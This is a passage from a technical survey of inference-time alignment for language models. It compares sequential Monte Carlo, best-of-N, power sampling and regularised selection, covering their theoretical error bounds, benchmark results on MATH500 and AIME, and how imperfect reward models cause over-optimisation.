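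Rejection sampling still depends on the base model to produce the step, and here it takes 5,000 draws per acceptance. Learning the step's value is no easier, since the step appears only about once in 10,000 completions from the prefix. The information would have to come from elsewhere, such as a program that recognises the step or training on similar problems.

As with the pruning in FUDGE and ARGS, reweighting can't recover a token that the proposal never draws. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so exact zeros usually come from truncation. Top-p truncation keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95 and removes the rest. If the target uses a removed token in 0.1% of steps, then 39% of the target's 500-step texts contain at least one removed token. The sampler can't produce those texts, so its total variation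 distance from the target is at least 0.39 however many particles it has.

Developers can instead define the truncated model as π_ref. The sampler can then be exact, but its target excludes those texts. This may be harmless if the removed tokens are mostly mistakes, but the sampler's weights and effective sample size can't show whether they are.

### Feeding good answers back into the context

An earlier section showed that a decoder choosing among N samples from the base model returns a text y with probability at most N·π_ref(y). That limit assumes a fixed prompt, because a frozen model's output distribution changes with the text in its context. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, avoid it by adding earlier high-reward answers to the context, so each new answer comes from a different proposal. The method returns the highest-scoring answer it has found.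 It doesn't correct for the changed proposal, so it searches for a good answer instead of sampling from π*.

The theory assumes that each pretraining document contains a prompt followed by several independent answers in one style, which may differ between documents. A model that has learned this data perfectly draws its next answer from a weighted average of the styles, where each style's weight is its probability given the answers already in the context. Therefore, no context can make the best answer more probable than it is in the style that favours it most.

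This means that if the best answer has probability P in its most favourable style, any method of this kind needs at least (1−ε)/P samples in the worst case to come within ε of the best reward. For methods that keep the original prompt, the bound uses the answer's average probability over all styles instead of P. This average is lower than P whenever the styles differ in how often they produce the answer.

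Suppose 1% of the data is in a careful style that gives the correct answer 10% of the time, while the other styles give it 0.01% of the time. From the original prompt, a correct answer takes about 910 draws on average. Suppose also that half of the careful answers score above a threshold, and that each of these is 1,000 times as probable in the careful style as in the others. The first answer above the threshold arrives after about 180 draws. Adding it to the context raises the probability of the careful style from 1% to 91%, and a correct answer then takes about 11 more draws.

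Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a variant that collects m good answers before using any of them. Let B be the number of samples that best-of-N needs, S the number needed when sampling in the most favourable style, and n̄ the expected number of draws to collect the m answers. If B is greater than n̄, the variant needs about S + √(n̄·(B−S)) samples, up to logarithmic factors. Otherwise it does no better than best-of-N. The saving is therefore largest on hard problems where a helpful style is easy to identify from the good answers.

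The theorem also relies on high-scoring answers that are not yet correct, but with a pass-or-fail verifier, the first answer above the threshold already solves the problem. Ordinary web pages seldom contain many independent answers to the same prompt. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining how the method could work than for predicting the size of the gain.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with two Qwen3 models on four sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. They used a process reward model for the scores and kept at most three earlier answers in the context. The method consistently beat best-of-N. Its advantage lasted or grew with the number of samples on MATH500 and the 2024 AIME problems, but best-of-N gradually caught up on the other three sets.

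With 128 samples on MATH500, adding earlier answers regardless of score did slightly worse than best-of-N on the easier problems and better on the harder ones, while the filtered version did better at every difficulty level. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, but accuracy fell at 0.90, which let in weak answers, and at 0.99, which rejected most answers. With a reward model that scored only final answers, accuracy dropped slightly at the largest budgets, and Yu and colleagues suspect that over-optimising the reward was the cause.

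## Do the bounds predict how SMC performs on language models?

The error bounds for SMC depend on the number of particles, the step-level coverage and the error in V̂. Measuring the last two requires the target distribution, which usually cannot be computed exactly. Golowich and colleagues therefore started with a task where it can be, and then moved on to mathematics problems.

### A task with a known target

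In their prompt-switching task, the base model is a language model with one prompt, and the target is the same model with another. The second prompt might ask for the same story in the style of a news article. The reward factor φ(y) is the probability of y under the target prompt divided by its probability under the base prompt, so π_ref·φ is already the target and Z is 1. The value function is the same ratio for a prefix:

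V*(s) = P(s | target prompt) / P(s | base prompt).

This holds because averaging φ over the base model's completions multiplies each completion's φ by its base probability, which cancels that probability in the denominator. SMC has no practical use here, since you can run the model with the target prompt instead, but the task lets the experimenter change coverage and value error one at a time.

To measure the output error, Golowich and colleagues average the log-probability the model gives to the token at each position, once over SMC's outputs and once over texts from the target. They do this under both prompts and add up the absolute differences. If, under one prompt, the tokens at position 10 average −2.1 in SMC's texts and −1.8 in the target's, that position adds 0.3 to the total. The measure is zero when the two distributions match, but it can also be zero when they differ, because it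 compares only averages. They wanted a weak measure because they used too few particles to bring the whole output distribution close to the target.

The first experiment tests the effect of errors in V̂. Qwen3-0.6B writes 64 tokens of a short story. The base and target prompts are identical, so the step-level coverage is 1. Each of the 50 instances uses a different misleading value estimate, built from a prompt that asks for the story in another style. The estimate favours that style early in the text, but this bias shrinks to zero by the last token.

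Golowich and colleagues measured the error in V̂ by the KL divergence from π*_h to π̂_h halfway through the text, because their estimates of the chi-square divergence in the theorem were too noisy. With 32 particles and 200 runs per instance, the correlation between this error and the output error was 0.81, so a straight line accounts for about two thirds of the variation. Other sets of prompts gave similar results. A single particle would ignore the scores and sample the target exactly, so the scores in this experiment can only add error.

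The second experiment tests coverage. It sets V̂ equal to V*, uses a target prompt that asks for a different style in each instance, and generates texts of 32 tokens. The worst-case coverage was extremely large and essentially impossible to compute, so Golowich and colleagues replaced it with the KL divergence from target to base model, divided by the number of tokens. With 32 particles, this average also correlated clearly with SMC's output error. But the total KL divergence also determines how many complete samples importance sampling needs, so the result confirms that distant targets are harder but doesn't show that step-level coverage is the right measure of distance.

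A third experiment varied the number of particles from 2 to 128, again over 50 instances, with imperfect value estimates. SMC's error fell as particles were added and was consistently lower than that of best-of-N and an approximate form of token reweighting, which the paper calls sequential importance sampling. This ranking fits the theory, since neither alternative converges to the target when V̂ is wrong. The experiment tests the direction of the effect of N more than its size. The upper bound falls as 1/√N and the best known lower bound as 1/N, and the true rate is unknown.

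### Finding a correct answer

For mathematics, Golowich and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model with about one billion parameters and a process reward model with seven billion. They compared SMC with best-of-N on each problem separately, because an average gain could hide many problems on which SMC does worse. Each method produced 32 texts and returned the one with the highest score. SMC resampled after blocks of 64 tokens on MATH500, where solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens, and after blocks of 128 on AIME, where the limit was 3,072. They cut each block at the last line break or full stop, because the reward model was unreliable in the middle of a sentence.

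Over 100 runs per problem, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and on most problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. For a problem with accuracy near 50%, chance can produce a gap of 14 points between two sets of 100 runs, so the individual exceptions are weak evidence that best-of-N is better on those problems, but the overall pattern is much too consistent to be chance.

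The theory did worse at predicting whether better value estimates give better accuracy. On ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues varied λ, an inverse temperature that multiplies the log-odds of the reward model's scores. Larger chi-square errors in V̂ often went with higher accuracy for a random final particle.

They suspect that a higher λ removes wrong partial solutions more effectively but also removes some prefixes that the target includes. Removing those prefixes makes the chi-square divergence very large, but it does little harm to someone who needs only one correct answer.

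A small example supports this explanation and shows where it fails. Suppose the base model begins a solution well 20% of the time, and that it succeeds 80% of the time after a good beginning and 10% of the time after a poor one. SMC with many particles resamples once, after the beginning, and the base model then finishes the solutions without further selection. Without any scores, 24% of solutions are correct.

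| Scores for good and poor beginnings | λ | Chi-square error | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.1 (exact) | 1 | 0 | 57% |
| The same, sharpened | 2 | 1.7 | 77% |
| The same, sharpened | 3 | 19.5 | 80% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 (wrong order) | 1 | 2.2 | 20% |
| The same, sharpened | 3 | 5.6 | 15% |

A third of all correct solutions have a poor beginning, and with λ = 3 the sampler almost never keeps such beginnings. This does not lower accuracy, because good beginnings succeed more often. When the scores rank beginnings in the wrong order, sharpening raises the chi-square error and lowers accuracy, as the theory suggests. The chi-square divergence does not distinguish scores that exaggerate a real difference from scores that get the order wrong, and only the second kind reduces accuracy here.

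Feng and colleagues compared decoding methods using one value function and 40 texts at a time. Their twisted SMC solved more problems than beam search or block-wise best-of-N, which keeps only the best prefix, so removing weak prefixes is not all that matters. Twisted SMC also did better when it resampled by √V̂ than by V̂, so flatter weights helped in their setting. Sharpening the weights therefore helps only to the extent that the scores are reliable.

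The mathematics runs also violate the theorem's assumption that the final score is the true reward. The reward model scores finished solutions as well as partial ones, and it makes mistakes, so SMC would return some wrong answers even with unlimited particles. Because the experiment covers only ten problems and the divergence is hard to estimate, it is stronger evidence that chi-square error can be misleading than that a larger error generally helps.

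### Other comparisons on benchmarks

Three other groups report how SMC compares with selecting among independent texts. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, an earlier version of *Rollout Roulette*, ran their particle filter with a budget of 64 texts per problem and a seven-billion-parameter reward model. Feng and colleagues generated 240 texts per problem in batches of 40, with at most five resamplings, and chose the answer by a weighted vote. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds*, used up to 32 particles and no reward model. Their target is the base model's probability raised to the fourth power, and they used short rollouts to help decide which prefixes to keep.

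The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved. The third column gives each paper's best reported result for selecting or voting among the same number of independent texts.

| Generator | One text | Independent texts | SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (Puri and colleagues) | 26.8 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Puri and colleagues) | 49.9 | 59.0 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct (Puri and colleagues) | 70.0 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
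| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (Puri and colleagues) | 79.6 | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| Llemma-7B, fine-tuned (Feng and colleagues) | 19.4 | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B, fine-tuned (Feng and colleagues) | 30.8 | 55.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Nguyen and colleagues) | 49.6 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Nguyen and colleagues) | 49.8 | 65.0 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B (Nguyen and colleagues) | 36.2 | 42.0 | 46.2 |

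SMC is ahead in every row, by 2.4 to 15.4 points. The AIME results of Puri and colleagues also favour SMC, but the 2024 set has only 30 problems. On that set, their particle filter solves one more problem than the parallel beam search with three of the models and two more with the fourth.

Some of these gains come from the way the final answer is chosen. To isolate the effect of resampling, Feng and colleagues take a plain majority vote, which uses no scores. Voting over texts from twisted SMC instead of independent texts raised accuracy from 41.2% to 44.2% with Llemma and from 52.8% to 55.6% with DeepSeek, so resampling improved the texts themselves.

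Nguyen and colleagues ran their sampler with and without rollouts, a rough test of whether lookahead helps as the theory predicts. Across three models and three benchmarks (MATH500, HumanEval and the science questions of GPQA), rollouts raised accuracy in six of the nine cases, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. The average gain was 2.4 points, and almost half of the total gain came from one model on GPQA. Each result comes from a single run of the benchmark.

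Nguyen and colleagues did not always get better results when they raised the limit on the number of particles. This does not contradict the convergence theorems, because the rollout scores change which prefixes survive without a matching correction to the weights. They acknowledge that this makes their method a heuristic that is not guaranteed to preserve its target distribution. Their sampler also uses fewer particles when one prefix is clearly ahead, so raising the limit does not always add particles.

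### Which comparisons use equal compute

Methods that generate the same number of texts can still use different amounts of compute. With caching, generating N particles takes about as much compute as generating N independent texts, as Puri and colleagues point out, but the compute for scoring differs.

| Comparison | Generation | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues: SMC and best-of-N, mathematics | Equal | After every block, against once per text |
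| Puri and colleagues: particle filter and best-of-N | Equal | After every step, against once per text |
| Puri and colleagues: particle filter and parallel beam search | Equal | After every step in both |
| Feng and colleagues: twisted SMC and weighted voting | Equal | Up to six times per text, against once |
| Nguyen and colleagues: SMC without rollouts and best-of-32 | At most equal | No reward model in either |

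Golowich and colleagues found that calls to the reward model were the main bottleneck. A MATH500 solution of 2,048 tokens has 32 blocks. If the reward model reprocesses the whole prefix after each block, it processes about 34,000 tokens per particle, compared with 2,048 for best-of-N. Since the reward model is also several times larger than the generator, SMC needs around 14 times as much arithmetic as best-of-N, enough for about 450 independent samples instead of 32. Caching the reward model's work could remove most of this difference. The comparison with 32 samples therefore shows that SMC gets more accuracy from the same number of generated texts, but not that it needs less computation to reach a given accuracy.

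Puri and colleagues' particle filter and beam search both score every step, so the extra scoring does not explain the filter's advantage. The extra scoring also does not affect the version of Nguyen and colleagues' sampler without rollouts. That version beat best-of-32 in six of nine cases, although they took the best-of-32 results from an earlier paper. Giannone and colleagues' certainty-weighted particle filter also beat independent samples without calling a reward model.

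Markovic-Voronov and colleagues count all the tokens a method generates per problem, including those it discards. On 82 HumanEval problems, the performance of best-of-N and of SMC guided by the reward alone levelled off early as the token budget grew, so adding particles without lookahead soon brought little improvement.

### Why the bounds exceed 1

Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. The bound for ordinary SMC is at least H/√N, even with exact values and a base model that already matches the target. With the 32 particles used in the prompt-switching experiments, the bound is therefore at least 5.7 for 32 tokens and 11.3 for 64. Bringing it below 1 would take more than 1,024 particles for 32 tokens and more than 4,096 for 64. Imperfect coverage and errors in the values make the bound larger still, and Golowich and colleagues note that the chi-square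 divergences in these experiments were far larger than N.

The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. In the earlier 500-token example, with exact values and 32 particles, SMC's output is about 0.05 from the target, while the bound is √(1.2/32)·500, or about 97.

Much of this gap comes from two steps in the proof. The proof first bounds the output error by how much the estimate of Z fluctuates between runs, but runs with very different estimates can still return good texts. It then adds up the sizes of the fluctuations at all H steps, although upward and downward fluctuations partly cancel. Both proof steps are valid for any target that meets the assumptions, which makes the result general but also loose.

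Resampling less often reduces H. With 40 particles and six stages (five resamplings and a final selection), the bound is 0.95 in the ideal case. But resampling less often also makes each block longer, which worsens coverage. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, a single block can raise the chance of success tenfold, and with a coverage of 10 the bound is 3.

The bounds also cover every possible event, including differences in wording that do not affect correctness. A sampler can be far from the target in total variation and still return correct solutions much more often than the base model. Golowich and colleagues leave open how to find a weaker measure that still captures whether the output is useful.

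### Small models and short texts

All these experiments used generators with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. The tests with a known target stopped at 64 tokens. The mathematics solutions were longer, but Feng and colleagues capped theirs at 768 tokens, and the other mathematics runs described here allowed at most 3,072. Current reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. A text of 30,000 tokens in blocks of 128 has about 234 steps, and even in the ideal case the bound would fall below 1 only with more than 55,000 particles.

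The gains may also be smaller for stronger generators. Puri and colleagues found that the particle filter led independent texts by 12 to 15 points for the two Llama models but only about 2.5 points for the two Qwen models trained for mathematics. Feng and colleagues found no lead with their DeepSeek generator on a set of easy arithmetic problems, where twisted SMC and the best weighted vote both reached 98.9%. They recommend the method mainly for generators that struggle to produce correct solutions. Stronger generators leave comparable room for improvement only on harder problems, which usually require longer solutions, and the error bound for SMC grows with the number of steps.

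## When does a more exact sample fail to give a better answer?

With enough particles, SMC can correct for errors in the value estimate V̂, but not for errors in the score of a finished text, because those change π* itself. If the reward model overrates a wrong solution, π* gives that solution too much probability, however many particles are used.

Let r̂ be the score the decoder uses and r the true reward, the quality people actually want. By the identity for J in the first section, a perfect sampler for the target built from r̂ falls short of the best achievable J by β times the KL divergence from that target to the one built from r. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses how much true reward is lost this way at a fixed β, and uses the result to explain why combining several reward models reduces the loss.

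An independent judge of quality helps distinguish the two kinds of error. When Khanov and colleagues steered too strongly with ARGS, the average reward fell, so the decoder was failing to increase the very quantity it was meant to increase. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a different failure with ARGS. As the strength 1/β increased, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the base model's fell below 40%. A tight cap on the reward prevented this decline. ARGS also scores prefixes badly, but that alone would not explain why texts with higher final scores were worse.

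### The loss that no decoder can avoid

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) calculates how much worse a decoder does when its reward is imperfect. The reward's error ε is the root-mean-square difference between the imperfect reward r̂ and the true reward r over texts from the base model. The decoder's regret is the average true reward of some better comparison distribution minus the decoder's own. The average coverage C of the comparison distribution is 1 plus its chi-square divergence from the base model.

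Their lower bound applies to any method that only samples from the base model and looks up probabilities and scores. For any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, some combination of true reward and reward model with error ε forces a regret of at least

¼·√(C·ε²) = ¼·ε·√C.

With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the unavoidable loss is 0.25. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that is a quarter of the range, although the typical error on a text from the base model is a tenth of the range.

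A small error can be this harmful because it may be concentrated on the rare texts that matter. Suppose the base model writes two rare kinds of text, each 1% of the time. One kind is worth 1, and all other texts are worth 0. The reward model scores both rare kinds 0.5 and everything else 0, so ε is only 0.07. A comparison distribution containing only the valuable kind has an average coverage of 100. Either rare kind could be the valuable one, and the scores don't distinguish them, so in at least one of the two cases the decoder picks the valuable kind at most half the time and loses at least 0.5.

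SMC faces the same limit. Value estimates computed from r̂, however accurate, contain no information about r beyond what r̂ already provides. A value estimate trained on separate evidence of true quality could help, but the same evidence could also improve r̂. The bound describes the worst case, and a decoder may lose much less when the reward model's errors fall on texts the decoder would not choose anyway.

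### Why best-of-N first improves and then worsens

Suppose the base model writes good texts 10% of the time, and r̂ correctly scores them 0.9. Another 0.1% of its texts are worthless but score 1, perhaps because they imitate the style of a good answer. The rest are worthless and score 0. Best-of-N returns a good text if its N draws include at least one good text and no overrated one. The probability is 65% for N = 10 and 95% for N = 50, but only 37% for N = 1,000 and close to zero for N = 10,000.

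For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough N, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N, up to a constant factor, by

C·log(1/ε)/N + ε·√N.

The term that shrinks as N grows accounts for the risk that no draw is as good as the comparison distribution's texts. The term that grows with N accounts for errors in r̂. Best-of-N makes each text at most N times as probable as it is under the base model, so its average coverage is at most N, and the average error on the texts it returns is at most ε·√N.

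The best N balances the two terms, and the regret then shrinks as ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N does better in the worst case. The general lower bound on regret shrinks in proportion to ε. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 therefore reduces the lower bound by the same factor, but reduces the worst-case regret of best-of-N by a factor of only 100.

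### What a fixed β protects against

Best-of-N moves further from the base model as N grows, but exact sampling at a fixed β always draws from the same distribution, π*. If r̂ lies between 0 and R, the KL divergence from π* to the base model is at most R/β.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) shows that a small change gives best-of-N this property. The modified method adds independent Gumbel noise with scale β to each score and returns the text with the highest total. This selects each of the N texts with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), exactly as importance sampling does. The noise also helps to hide the preference data used to train the reward model, which was its original purpose.

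The difference is clearest when all texts are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1. Best-of-N then returns a text whose score is too high by an average of 0.15 for N = 10 and 0.32 for N = 1,000, and this average error grows without limit as N increases. Under exact sampling with β = 0.05, the average error levels off at 0.1²/0.05 = 0.2.

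But π* can still be a bad target when β is fixed. In the example with overrated texts, setting β to 0.02 gives a target that puts 60% of its probability on overrated texts and 40% on good ones. With importance sampling, extra draws bring the output closer to this target but make the answers worse. The method returns a good text 95% of the time with 50 draws and 58% of the time with 1,000, and the figure approaches 40% as the sample becomes exact.

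As 1/β increases, the average true reward under π* changes at a rate equal to the covariance between r and r̂ among texts drawn from π*. Stronger steering therefore starts to do harm when higher scores begin to go with lower quality among the texts that the steered model already writes, even though the covariance under the base model may be strongly positive. In the example, the covariance under π* reaches zero at β of about 0.11, where π* produces good texts 97% of the time.

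A fixed β also does little to limit the reward model's errors on common texts. If it consistently overrates long answers, any finite β shifts probability towards them, and an exact sampler reproduces the shift.

### Regularised selection

The KL penalty is also weak against rare texts with very high scores. It allows π* to make a text up to exp(R/β) times as probable as the base model does, which is about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues replace it with a chi-square penalty and sample from the distribution that maximises

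E_π[r̂(y)] − (β/2)·χ²(π‖π_ref).

The solution multiplies each text's base probability by (r̂(y) − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so it never exceeds about R/β, which is roughly 10 in the same case.

Their algorithm draws N texts and finds the λ that makes the average multiplier 1. It then goes through base-model texts, accepting each with probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest possible multiplier, and outputs the first one accepted. N has to be large enough for this procedure to work, but raising it further does not strengthen the steering.

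The table applies the selection rules to the example with overrated texts.

| Selection rule | Good texts | Overrated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Best of 50 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| Best of 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Exact sample from π*, β = 0.11 | 97.3% | 2.4% |
| Exact sample from π*, β = 0.02 | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Chi-square penalty, β = 0.091 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Chi-square penalty, β = 0.018 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

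Setting β about five times too low ruins the KL-penalised sampler but barely affects the chi-square-penalised one. The example favours the chi-square penalty because the overrated texts are rare. If they were as common as the good ones, no setting in the table would reliably avoid them.

Huang and colleagues prove that their sampler's regret is within a constant factor of the lower bound when β = ε/√C. For rewards between 0 and 1, the sampler needs about √C/ε draws, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give β = 0.01 and 100 draws. In practice C and ε are unknown, so users still have to tune β.

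They also point out that sampling from the KL-penalised π* can fail to achieve this rate whatever the value of β. Jain and colleagues prove that it achieves the rate when errors are normally distributed, which makes very large overestimates extremely rare. The number of complete samples their guarantee requires grows exponentially with R/β. Good prefix scores could reduce that number for SMC, but it would still target π*.

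Huang and colleagues compared the chi-square sampler with best-of-N on GSM8K, using four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Mistral-7B, with up to 8,192 texts per problem.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Chi-square sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| Llama-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| Armo-RM | +63.7 | +53.2 |

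The chi-square sampler avoided the loss with OASST, the weakest reward model, but gained less than best-of-N with Armo-RM. The comparison favours the chi-square sampler, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N performed about as well. They expected this for pass-or-fail tasks, where every correct text is equally valuable. Conditioning on success makes average and worst-case coverage equal, so a tuned best-of-N nearly matches the optimal rate.

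### When the evidence consists of comparisons

People often judge texts by comparing them, so the true reward may have no meaningful numerical scale. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, therefore measure a decoder by its win rate, mainly against fresh texts from the base model. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two texts from the base model, counting a wrongly called tie as half a mistake. By these measures, best-of-N with the right N is optimal, and the chi-square sampler can be arbitrarily worse. Multiplying all scores by ten changes the squared error and the chi-square sampler's output, but not which text best-of-N selects.

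Best-of-N still over-optimises under these measures if N is too large. In the example with overrated texts, r̂ misorders only about 0.1% of pairs, yet the best of 1,000 texts is overrated 63% of the time. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises moving too much probability onto texts that are rare under the base model, and prove that its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. They also show that a low rate of misordered pairs does not guarantee a small loss in average true reward. Their result does not contradict Huang and colleagues' result, because the two papers measure different losses.

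Group preferences can also be circular, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No single score can represent such a cycle. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) use a model that predicts which of two texts people would prefer, and look for a distribution over the sampled texts that no other text beats more than half the time. They prove that the unavoidable loss is then of order ε·C instead of ε·√C, where C is now the largest average coverage that any distribution can have.

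With 100 equally likely responses and ε = 0.004, the lower bound on the loss is 0.14, while the formula for numerical rewards gives 0.01 for the same C and ε. The two losses are on different scales, but errors clearly cause more loss as coverage worsens. For free-form text, this C is at least one over the probability of the rarest possible text, so the guarantee is weak for long answers. In practice, using 64 texts per prompt nevertheless raised the method's win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries and from 44.1% to 68.8% on a set of general requests.

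### Choosing how strongly to select

The right strength also depends on the prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) considers rules that weight each text by a function w of its score. Its bound on the loss includes a sampling error and a reward error. The sampling error shrinks exponentially with N, but the reward error is ε·√E[w²]/E[w], averaged over the base model, and does not depend on N. More aggressive weights raise both the expected score and the reward error.

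They conclude that hard selection suits prompts where high scores are rare, and more cautious selection suits those where many texts score near the maximum. Their method uses the sampled scores to estimate which case applies, then adjusts the selection rule. It did better than fixed rules across a range of models and tasks. However, the theoretical argument compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that one rule is better for a given prompt.

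Scores alone are not enough to choose the best N, because the highest score keeps rising as N grows, even when quality falls. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best N from logs that contain one answer of known quality per prompt. The method predicts the quality of best-of-N's output, then uses the logged answers to correct the prediction. It weights each answer by the factor by which best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability. This factor depends only on the answer's rank among the base model's texts, and extra samples are enough to estimate that rank.

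The test used GSM8K and two reward models, each with fewer than two billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from generating one text to taking the best of 256.

| Base model | OASST | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

The same OASST model helped the weakest generator and harmed the other two, so a reward model's usefulness depends on the texts it ranks. For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, the best choice was N = 1, but picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy led to a harmful choice in 73 of 100 repetitions. A more cautious rule, which accepts a larger N only when a lower confidence limit on the improvement is above zero, reduced this to 14. The cautious rule gains less when the reward model is good. With Gemma and Skywork, it gained 20.6 points instead of 23.7.

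In theory, the cautious rule makes a harmful choice at most 5% of the time, but only with enough data. For N = 256, the weights on the 3,973 logged answers were so uneven that their effective sample size was about 25. This weight degeneracy also makes it hard to check whether strong selection is safe.

### Are more probable answers more often correct?

Power sampling needs no reward model, but it still relies on a substitute for quality, because its reward is in effect log π_ref(y), with 1/β = α − 1. The covariance rule applies too, as *When are likely answers right?* notes. Raising α improves accuracy on a prompt only if more probable answers to that prompt tend to be correct.

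The study tested this with eight decoding methods and six benchmarks, using Qwen and Olmo models. Across different prompts, accuracy usually rose with the probability of the answer. This relationship was strongest on MATH500 and reversed for base models on an instruction-following benchmark. Among 32 answers to the same prompt, however, the correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average.

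A likely explanation is that probability partly reflects how hard a problem is. A model may give high probability to most of its answers to an easy problem and low probability to most of its answers to a hard one. Probability then predicts which problem the model got right without showing which answer to either problem is right. This fits the finding by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues that log-probability separates correctly answered problems from the others, because that test also compared different problems.

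Changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable texts, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Even at its best setting, no method reliably beat ordinary low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Power sampling did best on MATH500, so the gains that Nguyen and colleagues achieved there may be larger than those it can achieve elsewhere. The main experiments limited answers to 3,072 tokens and switched off the Qwen3 models' long reasoning mode, so the results may differ for models that reason at length.

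The link between probability and correctness tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate. Across combinations of model, method and benchmark, the strength of this link correlated with accuracy at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for models with further training. Sharpening is therefore least reliable on the problems where the model is least accurate. The same weakness affects voting. With low-temperature samples, weighting votes by the answer's probability often did worse than counting them equally. Taking the votes from power samples instead mostly improved accuracy on MATH500 but lowered it on GPQA and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

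## What can fine-tuning do that steering a frozen model cannot?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that one ordinary sample reflects the reward. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes texts, a checker or reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring texts more probable. Korbak and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with the KL penalty from the first section has the same target as SMC, π*, because it minimises KL(π_θ‖π*), where π_θ is the model in training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning with SMC on agents whose weights the user cannot change.

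More particles shrink SMC's error, but drawing more samples from a fine-tuned model does not shrink the model's error, which depends on its network and its training. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model ‖ π*), which can stay small even when the model misses many of the answers π* would give. Suppose π* begins half of its answers with "Yes" and half with "No", and a model learns only the "Yes" answers, in the right proportions. Its divergence from π* is log 2, or 0.69 nats, so it falls short of the best penalised reward by 0.69β. With β = 0.01 the shortfall is under 0.01, so restoring the "No" answers would barely improve the training objective. Without the penalty, every distribution over the highest-scoring texts is equally good, and how much variety survives depends on the course of training.

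### When training pays for itself

Training uses a fixed amount of compute, while SMC uses extra compute on every query. If training takes 2 million sampled texts, and each takes three times the compute of an ordinary sample because the model also has to update its weights, the total equals 6 million ordinary samples. An SMC sampler with 32 particles generates 31 more texts per query than the trained model, so the two methods have used the same compute after 6,000,000/31, or roughly 200,000 queries. Training therefore uses less compute overall for a popular chatbot, which soon passes that number, while SMC uses less for someone analysing a few thousand documents.

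The number of queries needed before fine-tuning saves compute overall depends heavily on the sampler. If a large reward model reprocesses the whole prefix after every block, 32 particles could use as much compute as about 450 samples, as estimated in an earlier section. Fine-tuning would then use less total compute after about 13,000 queries. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) implements power sampling by repeatedly rewriting the end of a text and accepting or rejecting the change, which generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. Compared with this sampler, fine-tuning uses less total compute only after about 770,000 queries.

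The calculation assumes that both methods give equally good answers. It omits several other things:

- Developers pay for tuning and failed runs, and they must train again when the base model or the reward changes.
- SMC may have a fixed cost of its own, if it needs a learned value estimate.
- Particles run in parallel, so the delay grows less than the arithmetic. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, ran 64 particles on MATH500 in 1.5 to 3.1 times the time of one ordinary answer.
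- Training can make answers longer. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the average answer to a competition problem grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens.

### What the weights retain

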